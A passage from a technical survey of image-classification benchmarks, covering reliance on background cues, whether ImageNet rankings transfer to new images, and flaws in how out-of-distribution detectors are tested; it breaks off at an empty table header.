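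CLIP models did noticeably worse in the unusual surroundings. The surroundings had less influence on ImageNet models, which could be more robust than CLIP on this test. But CounterAnimal was designed to expose CLIP's weaknesses, so it has the opposite bias to the older tests. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on spurious cues, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues, and found it more robust than the linear classifiers it was compared with. Each type of model may do better on tests designed to expose the other's weaknesses. CLIP also had its own difficulties, such as ambiguous class names ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) and writing in the picture.

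Backgrounds also probably don't cause the whole drop on CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used OCCAM to separate objects from their backgrounds before classification, but this hardly changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two large CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and object size, and to confusion between similar species. Photographs taken in different places differ in more than their backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by pasting the same object into different scenes.

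Language models that accept images can also respond to such cues. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for spurious features in 100 ImageNet classes and reports a 14-point gap for GPT-4o-mini on great white sharks, associated with the presence of other fish. This gap may be somewhat inflated because the study reports the largest one among many candidate features.

### What happens when only the object is left?

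Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around objects in ReImageNet, and these boxes seem to allow a direct test of how much classifiers rely on context. The researchers cropped the validation images to 96,051 individual boxes, which cover 33% of the original picture on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, which cover 82% on average, by enlarging boxes as far as possible without touching another labelled object. The table gives accuracy in percent.

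| Model | Type | Full image | Largest tight crop | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet-trained | 91.4 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet-trained | 87.8 | 78.5 | 55.4 | 74.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet-trained | 88.3 | 79.6 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text | 89.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | Language | 75.4 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 65.8 |

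EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on tight crops but only 13.6 on expanded ones. Volkov and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models can lose up to 33% accuracy without scene context, and that language models are much more robust.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of context, because cropping also changes the object's scale. Networks take inputs of a fixed size, so a small object in a tight crop ends up much larger and blurrier than in the full picture. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet models are not optimised for small, tightly cropped objects. Expanding the crop restores some of the surroundings and makes the object smaller in the frame, so either change could explain the recovery. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping to the object raised the accuracy of older networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects.

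Scoring is also stricter for crops. On a full image with several labelled objects, a model is correct if it names any one of them, but when the objects are cropped separately, it must name each one, even the smallest. When Volkov and colleagues used only the largest crop from each image, the losses shrank to between 6 and 11 points. Missing context probably doesn't explain most of the loss on expanded crops, since these keep most of the picture and a picture with a single box would not need cropping at all.

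Isolating the effect of context requires keeping the object at the same size and position and changing only what surrounds it. Bersch and colleagues came closer to this by placing cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. The loss of context is probably not the only cause of this drop, because such backgrounds are also unusual for the networks.

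### When is context legitimate evidence?

Some objects are impossible to identify without their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues give the example of white cream on a person's skin, which is probably sunscreen on a beach and probably body paint at a festival. Xiao and colleagues also note that people use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurry or distorted. On this view, a classifier that ignored context would lose useful evidence.

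Some experiments support the view that ImageNet classifiers rely on background and context. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that cropping to the object raised accuracy on Hard ImageNet by 5.5 points, while combining predictions from the object and its context raised it by 8 points. Xiao and colleagues found that training a network with random backgrounds made it more robust to background changes but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

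Relying on context is risky because the association between context and label may not hold where people use the classifier. In ImageNet's training set, every picture with a hummingbird feeder is labelled "hummingbird". Suppose a garden camera photographs a feeder all day and a hummingbird is present in 2% of the pictures. A classifier that labels every picture of a feeder "hummingbird" would be wrong 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues add that most ImageNet pictures contain an object people can recognise, so networks seem to use the background more than people would need to.

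Much of the disagreement is therefore about the intended use. Context is reasonable evidence if it predicts the class in the images the classifier will be used on and doesn't override clear evidence from the object. The feeder fails the second condition even without a change of location, because a visible bee should be enough to rule out "hummingbird". Whether texture is reasonable evidence also depends on the use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images rely on texture much more than ImageNet networks do, which makes sense for recognising farmland, since surface pattern is much of what distinguishes a field.

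## Do gains on these benchmarks carry over to other images?

A classifier's ImageNet score is a much better guide to how it will rank against other classifiers on new images than to how accurate it will be. Accuracy often falls sharply on new photographs, but the ranking mostly stays the same. However, the ImageNet ranking is a poor guide for many images that did not come from the web, such as medical scans, and a stable ranking does not rule out reliance on spurious features.

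### What a wider claim requires

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from psychological testing, where researchers have to justify the step from a test score to a claim about a trait such as intelligence. They break the claim that ImageNet scores measure progress in image classification into three inferences:

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
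|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The result holds for unlimited images from the same source | The test images are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and image sources, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It holds for image classification in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the images represent the classes, and the metric reflects good performance |

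These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Freiesleben and Zezulka, citing Moritz Hardt's 2026 book on benchmarks, note that a score can still be informative if earlier results on the same test images influenced the model, though the margin of error may be much wider.

The "result" in the table can be an accuracy or a rank, and a rank is easier to extrapolate. If every model's accuracy drops by ten points on a new set of images, the ranking stays the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute error rates.

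They also find faults in the third inference. Under top-5 scoring, a model gets full marks for a photo of a miniature schnauzer if it answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". It gets none if it answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog is in a street.

### Accuracy on the line

Models' scores on the original test sets closely predicted their scores on the rebuilt ones. *Accuracy on the Line* examined how far this pattern extends, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. The researchers trained models on images from one source, tested them on images from that source and another, and plotted one accuracy against the other. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line. The table shows how well a line fits, measured by R² (1 is a perfect fit), after the transformation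 explained below.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another benchmark | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.98 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
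| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, on more of the dataset or with different settings only moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on other images. The worst exception to this pattern was a set of tissue slides in which models look for tumours. Models that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from another hospital.

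The experiments also help explain the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. Models trained only on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images if they choose among the ten matching classes. These models were also less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. So the drop seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10's particular images and partly from the new images being harder.

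### Why the points fall on a line

Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, which came close to reproducing the drops on the rebuilt test sets, also shows how such lines can arise. In that model, a classifier with skill s is right whenever the image's difficulty plus a standard normal random number is less than s. If the difficulties are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this sum is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the classifier's accuracy, which statisticians call the probit transform, therefore gives

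Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

The right-hand side is a straight-line function of skill. Writing the equation once for the old test set (μ₁, σ₁) and once for the new one (μ₂, σ₂), and then eliminating s, gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Suppose the difficulties of the old images have a standard deviation of 0.75, and those of the new images are 0.5 higher on average with a standard deviation of 1.33. Then u is 1.25 / 1.67 = 0.75 and v is −0.5 / 1.67 = −0.3. For a model with 80% accuracy on the old images, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the transformed new accuracy is 0.75 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.33, and Φ(0.33) is about 63%. A model with 90% accuracy on the old images gets about 75% on the new ones. The second model's lead grows from 10 points to about 12, even though the slope on the transformed scale is below 1.

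The slope u is always positive, so in this model a better old score always means a better new score. This follows from the assumptions that each classifier has a single skill level and that an image is equally difficult for all classifiers. The model can therefore explain a stable ranking but gives no independent reason to expect one. Some evidence supports its account of difficulty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how confusing they are for a classifier and found that shifted test sets contain more confusing images, which explained much of the drop in accuracy.

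*Accuracy on the Line* offers another explanation, in which two classes form clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. Moving to new data shifts the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. With so many dimensions, a random direction almost certainly has little to do with the features that any given classifier uses. The shift therefore affects all classifiers in nearly the same way, and their accuracies on the original and new data stay on a line. The line can break if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A change in a spurious feature could also break it, since it alters something the classifiers have learned to use.

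### New photographs of familiar objects

ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows everyday objects from varied viewpoints, at varied rotations and against varied backgrounds. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports that standard ImageNet models lose 40 to 45 percentage points on it, so a model with 76% on ImageNet would get 31% to 36%. This drop is strong evidence against using an ImageNet score to predict accuracy on other images, but not against using it to rank models, because accuracy on ObjectNet also follows a linear trend with accuracy on ImageNet (*Accuracy on the Line*).

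Part of the problem may be that ImageNet's pictures are too typical. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by choosing web pictures from their captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the result. They argue that people who choose pictures by looking at them favour stereotypical examples. Choosing by caption introduces less of this bias because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

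In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new images without labelling them, such as measuring how confident the model is on those images. They used 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most methods did well when the shift was artificial damage such as noise or blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts. So anyone who needs an accuracy figure for their own pictures still has to label some of them.

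### A dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet

All these tests score models that have already been trained. Salaudeen and Hardt instead tested whether the designs that researchers developed on ImageNet are better in general or just suit ImageNet. They built ImageNot, which has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each but otherwise differs from ImageNet as much as possible. For the classes, they chose WordNet nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". For each noun, they took the web pictures whose captions were closest to its dictionary definition, according to a language model that had not been trained on ImageNet. Nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

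They then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They already knew the ImageNet ranking, so they gave every design the same number of tuning runs, fixed in advance, to avoid adjusting the training until the rankings matched.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design beat AlexNet by 20 percentage points rather than 28. In relative terms the gain was similar, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every score by AlexNet's and plotted the two datasets against each other, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.99.

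This is good evidence that ten years of work on ImageNet produced better designs, not just designs that fit one set of pictures. It is weaker evidence about small gains, because nine designs spread over 28 points are much easier to rank than two that differ by half a point. When the team trained the same designs from scratch on CIFAR-10, their ranking held on average, but the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped.

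### Images that did not come from the web

ImageNot's pictures differ from ImageNet's in many ways, but both sets come from the web. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues showed that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better after further training on other tasks, but the 12 datasets they used came from the web too. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83%, trained each one further on each dataset, and tuned the settings extensively.

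Across all models, those with better ImageNet scores tended to get better results. The pattern mostly disappeared among models above 70% on ImageNet, which are the only ones in the table. All metrics are on a scale from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.10 means that a model ten points better on ImageNet tends to be one point better on the task.

| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
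| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal scans | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Most models already scored above 99% on the satellite images, so there was almost nothing left to gain. The retinal scans left plenty of room to improve, but a better ImageNet model did not help. With larger input images, more training data and more varied alterations of the training images, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896 in the associated Kaggle contest. The deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with similar changes, and the winning entry scored 0.936.

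The correlations are imprecise because they are based on fewer than 19 models within a range of about 13 points. They also depend on the metric used. For melanoma, plain accuracy matched the ImageNet ranking more closely than the AUROC in the table did.

The narrow range can't fully explain why these results differ from those on ImageNot, because eight of the nine designs tested there also score above 70% on ImageNet. The further training can't fully explain it either, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they repeated their procedure on CIFAR-10. They suspect the difference comes from the source of the images, and by one standard measure of distance their six datasets are further from ImageNet than Kornblith's 12. They also cite a 2021 study by Tuggener and colleagues, who trained 500 designs from scratch on a mixture of web and other datasets and found that their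 accuracy correlated poorly with their accuracy on ImageNet.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's case for extrapolating rankings draws on CIFAR-10, ImageNot and Shirali and Hardt's captioned pictures. All of these images come from the web, so it seems safest to limit their conclusion to web photographs. Even for those, the best model can depend on the task. *LOVM* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for choosing among image–text models, points out that an ImageNet ranking is the same for every dataset, so it can't reflect changes in rank between datasets.

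### Would reliance on spurious features show up?

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If cows stand on grass in both test sets, models that rely more on the grass may score higher on both, and a plot of scores on one set against scores on the other can still follow a line.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out when a new test set would expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They prove that accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original and new test sets, disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show this correlation, so they conclude that these datasets are poor tests of whether models avoid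 spurious features. They recommend looking for events that change the usual associations in the data, such as a pandemic.

Even if a test set contains misleading images, average accuracy can hide a model's errors on them. Suppose a test set has 80 cows on grass and 20 on sand. Model A recognises 60 of the cows on grass and 14 on sand, while model B recognises 74 and 8. Model B has the higher total, 82 to 74, but does much worse on sand.

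In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such hidden groups. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which of the new images each model got right. They used a program to search for a subset of those images on which models with higher accuracy on the original source did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on the original source and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On the other image datasets, the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 6% to 40% of the images.

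The negative correlations also appeared in models that the program had not used in its search, so they are not just a product of fitting particular models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The 55,000 X-rays need not all contain a misleading feature, because a weaker model can score higher on a subset even if most of the images in it don't favour that model. For example, two models might get the same result on 70 of 100 images, with only the better model right on another 20 and only the weaker one right on the last 10. Removing the 20 leaves 80 images on which the weaker model scores higher, although only 10 of them favour it.

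Label errors could also contribute to the negative correlation, because a better model names the true class more often and is therefore marked wrong more often when the label is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. That check is inconclusive, because when nearly every model fails on an image, there is little variation between models to correlate. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Teney, Lin and colleagues report negative correlations on multiple real-world datasets, so they are not limited to specially selected subsets.

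The subset study did not use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But Neuhaus and colleagues made a network less reliant on cues such as bird feeders without changing its ImageNet accuracy. A second test set would reveal this reduced reliance only if it contained enough pictures of the cues without the objects.

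## How do these datasets mislead tests of out-of-distribution detectors?

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns every picture to one of its ten classes, even a picture of a mushroom. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag such pictures so that a system can reject them or ask a person. Researchers usually test detectors by treating CIFAR-10 or ImageNet as the known images and another dataset as the unknown ones. Many "unknown" sets contain objects from the known classes, which makes good detectors look worse than they are. Unknown images also often come from a different source than the known ones, so a detector can score well by responding to the source instead of the new objects.

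### The usual test

A detector gives each image x a score S(x) and accepts the image as known if the score is above a threshold. The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the classifier's confidence in its top class. The classifier computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

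S(x) = the largest p_k

If a three-class classifier gives an image logits of 5, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.98. For a second image with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.67, so an MSP detector treats it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

Other detectors look at the features h(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis detector compares them with the average features μ_k of each class's training images. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, write its score as

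S(x) = max over k of −(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around the class averages. The score is high if the image is close to the average of some class, and differences count for less in directions where training images vary a lot. Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance on the first feature but only 0.25 on the second.

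Most papers report two metrics, FPR@95 and AUROC. FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known test images, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised the choice of test images. For CIFAR-10, the harder "near" sets show other objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), and the easier "far" sets show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, it sorted the sets by how difficult they were for detectors. New methods still use this framework. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC gain of 1.63% on it, which is small enough that even modest faults in the images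 matter.

### Known objects in "unknown" images

Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD set actually show known classes, and a perfect detector scores every truly unknown image below every known one. If the mislabelled 20% are like other known images, the detector accepts 95% of them at the usual threshold and none of the rest, so

FPR@95 = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0 = 19%

For AUROC, the detector always ranks a known image above a truly unknown one, but it is right only half the time when both images are really known:

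AUROC = 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 50% = 90%

A perfect detector therefore gets a clearly imperfect score. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that this level of contamination is common. They checked 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers pair with ImageNet for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table applies the calculation above to some of their results, in percent.

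| OOD set | Images with a known class | FPR@95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 57 | 70 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54 | 72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 40 | 79 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24 | 87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19 | 90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5 | 98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2 | 99 |

Some of the overlap is in the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases the class is new, but the picture also contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in the sky or a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

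Real contamination is less regular than in the calculation, because the known object is often small or in the background. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier. The best had an FPR@95 of 40.2% on Species. This beats the "perfect" detector's 54%, but only because a detector scores better on this test when it fails to recognise known objects and rejects them. On a sample of Species that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, the best FPR@95 was 15.1%. Across 11 OOD sets, cleaning lowered the average from 22.6% to 12.2%. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images, and picking the best of 21 detectors on so few images favours lucky ones.

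Contamination can also distort comparisons, because better detectors recognise more of the in-distribution objects in the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the test counted the image as correctly rejected. For one vision transformer, cleaning the Species sample lowered the FPR@95 of MSP by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis detector by 33.2, which widened the gap between the two by more than 7 points.

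To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might have shown, even part of an object from an ImageNet class. This required some research into what the ImageNet classes cover. They could include northern elephant seals, which are not sea lions (an ImageNet class), but had to exclude Sumatran orangutans because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class covers them.

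OpenOOD fixes only part of the problem. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet, they added NINCO but kept SSB-hard, and they average the two for the near-OOD score. If SSB-hard limits a perfect detector to an AUROC of 79%, its average can be at most about 90%. The best score in their main results is 78.2%, so the room for improvement is roughly half what it seems.

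### A training class used as the unknown one

Contamination is worst when the classifier was trained on an entire "unknown" class. In July 2026, the independent researcher Balachandran reported such a case in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. A detector tested on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, got an AUROC of 32.6%. A detector that had learned nothing would get about 50%, so a score this far below chance is odd.

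The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector had used the same training documents to learn what known documents look like. Memos were close to the centre of the known documents, so the detector correctly scored them higher than most other known documents. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 91.1%.

Balachandran proposes a quick check for this kind of leak. A simple classifier given the labels should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the network learned to distinguish it, while detectors given only known images should do badly. In tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

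Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairings of CIFAR-trained networks with unknown sets. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set. That pairing has no leak but is very hard, because CIFAR-10's broad classes cover many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-100's narrow ones. This type of leak is therefore mainly a risk for researchers who create their own unknown class by splitting a dataset. The audit did not cover tests that used ImageNet as the known images.

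### New objects or a new source?

Even a test set without known objects can mislead if its pictures differ from the known images in other ways. If all the known images come from Flickr and all the unknown ones from a museum archive, a detector can do well on the test by recognising museum lighting. It would then reject a museum's photograph of a known object and might accept a Flickr photograph of an unknown one.

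Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove such differences by taking unknown images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. They excluded any class above or below a known class in WordNet's hierarchy, and all living things, because WordNet sorts these inconsistently (it does not list cattle under herbivores, for instance). They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones and another six hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images.

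The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 networks. Max-Logit uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability, ViM combines logits with features, and ASH-B prunes and rescales features. In the last column, the known images are drawings of ImageNet classes from the ImageNet-Sketch dataset.

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Drawings of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
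|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another collection, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly worse than MSP, and none of the nine detectors in the study beats MSP by a full point. The last column shows how strongly style affects detectors, with MSP the least affected. Values below 50% mean that a detector usually rates a drawing of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one.

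The comparison between the first two columns is not perfectly controlled, because ImageNet-OOD also differs in having no animal or plant classes. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate network to measure how far each image is from the nearest ImageNet picture. Among images at similar distances, three newer detectors, including ViM, were better at flagging artistic renditions of known objects than photographs of unknown ones.

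They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so it has no basis for separating known classes from unknown ones, and the AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred ImageNet pictures as unknown and scored noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Low-level image properties alone can evidently change these scores, though this test doesn't show how much they matter in a trained network.

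The finding that newer detectors barely beat MSP does not hold for all classifiers. Yang and colleagues tested 13 networks, all convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues got a similar result for a ResNet-50 also trained only on ImageNet-1K. On the NINCO classes that do not appear in ImageNet-21K, its FPR@95 was 76.0% with MSP and 77.0% with the Mahalanobis detector. But for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, FPR@95 was 56.5% with MSP and 31.7% with the Mahalanobis detector.

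Yang and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether a detector should find new classes or catch the classifier's mistakes. Max-Logit was slightly better than MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD because it gave higher scores to misclassified images of known classes, not because it gave lower scores to the new images. This makes Max-Logit worse for someone who wants a warning before the classifier makes an error. When the team counted the misclassified images as ones to reject, Max-Logit had an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 86.9% for MSP.

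### No detector wins everywhere

Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairings of known and unknown sets, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the known images. No detector was always best. The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairings when the networks were trained on all their training images, but on only 7 when they were trained on a tenth. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

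They also used artificial two-dimensional points to show that neither type of detector can be best in general. In one example, the unknown points are far from both the known points and the boundary between the two known classes. A classifier becomes more confident further from its boundary, so MSP gets every comparison wrong, with an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on distance gets 100%. In the other example, the unknown points are near the boundary, with a few stray known points close by. MSP gets 100% and the distance detector gets 32.5%.

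OpenOOD shows the same inconsistency on real images. The table gives some of its AUROC values in percent. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and ASH is the family of methods that includes ASH-B.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
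| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

A researcher who tested only on ImageNet would choose ASH, which is the worst of the four detectors on CIFAR-10. One who tested only on CIFAR-10 would choose KNN, which does worse than MSP on ImageNet's near sets. The datasets may not be the only cause, because the networks also differ (ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet).

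Detectors can depend on assumptions that hold for some networks and not others. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *COSTARR* that an earlier method relied on unknown images having larger features than known ones, while other researchers had observed the opposite. Papers also report results on several OOD sets and two metrics, so many variants of a method have a chance to score best on some set or metric, as on leaderboards with several criteria.

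A detector that does well on photographs can still fail on trivial inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of these images as known objects. MSP rejected them all, although its FPR@95 on NINCO was much worse than the Mahalanobis detector's.

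### Classes the network has already seen

Many strong classifiers train on ImageNet-21K or on huge collections of web pictures before they train on ImageNet-1K. Some "unknown" classes were therefore part of their earlier training and are missing only from the final list of answers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn in *ICONIC-444* that this may inflate results on ImageNet-OOD, because all its pictures come from ImageNet-21K, but they do not measure the effect.

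Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps because the pretraining data include the unknown classes. They separated the NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K from those that do not. If this overlap explained the benefit of pretraining, the benefit should be larger for the classes in ImageNet-21K. The table gives the FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis detector in percent.

| Network | NINCO classes | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Improvement |
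|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | In ImageNet-21K | 60.6 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Vision transformer | Not in ImageNet-21K | 56.6 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt | In ImageNet-21K | 66.8 | 52.6 | 14.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Not in ImageNet-21K | 59.3 | 31.0 | 28.3 |

The vision transformer fits the prediction, but ConvNeXt shows the opposite pattern. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference overall. They advise caution because one group has only 9 classes and the other has 55, and the groups differ in difficulty. Pretraining clearly helps with classes that were not among the pretraining labels, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Familiarity could still raise scores for particular classes, and the pretraining images may include classes that were never labelled.

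### Unknown images from inside ImageNet

Mislabeled ImageNet images can serve as unknown images that come from the same source as the known ones. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced Fi-ImageNet-1k, a set of 655 ImageNet validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes. They started from 2,597 images that the ReImageNet annotators had marked as "uncertain" or as having no ImageNet class.

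For each image, the annotators saw the original label, a description by the language model GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also saw the ImageNet classes that an image–text model ranked closest to the picture, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. Two annotators judged each image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept the image only if all three then agreed. An image counted as unknown only if it showed an object that the annotators could name and contained no ImageNet object. One example is a picture of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, whose original label was "electric ray".

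Only a quarter of the candidates, 655 images, passed. Of the rest, 962 showed an ImageNet class and 980 remained unclear. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had marked as having no ImageNet class, 197 contained one. The 655 that passed show 522 different things, and just over half show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument.

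The table gives FPR@95 in percent. The first three columns of results use the best of 21 detectors for each network and dataset.

| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k, MSP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
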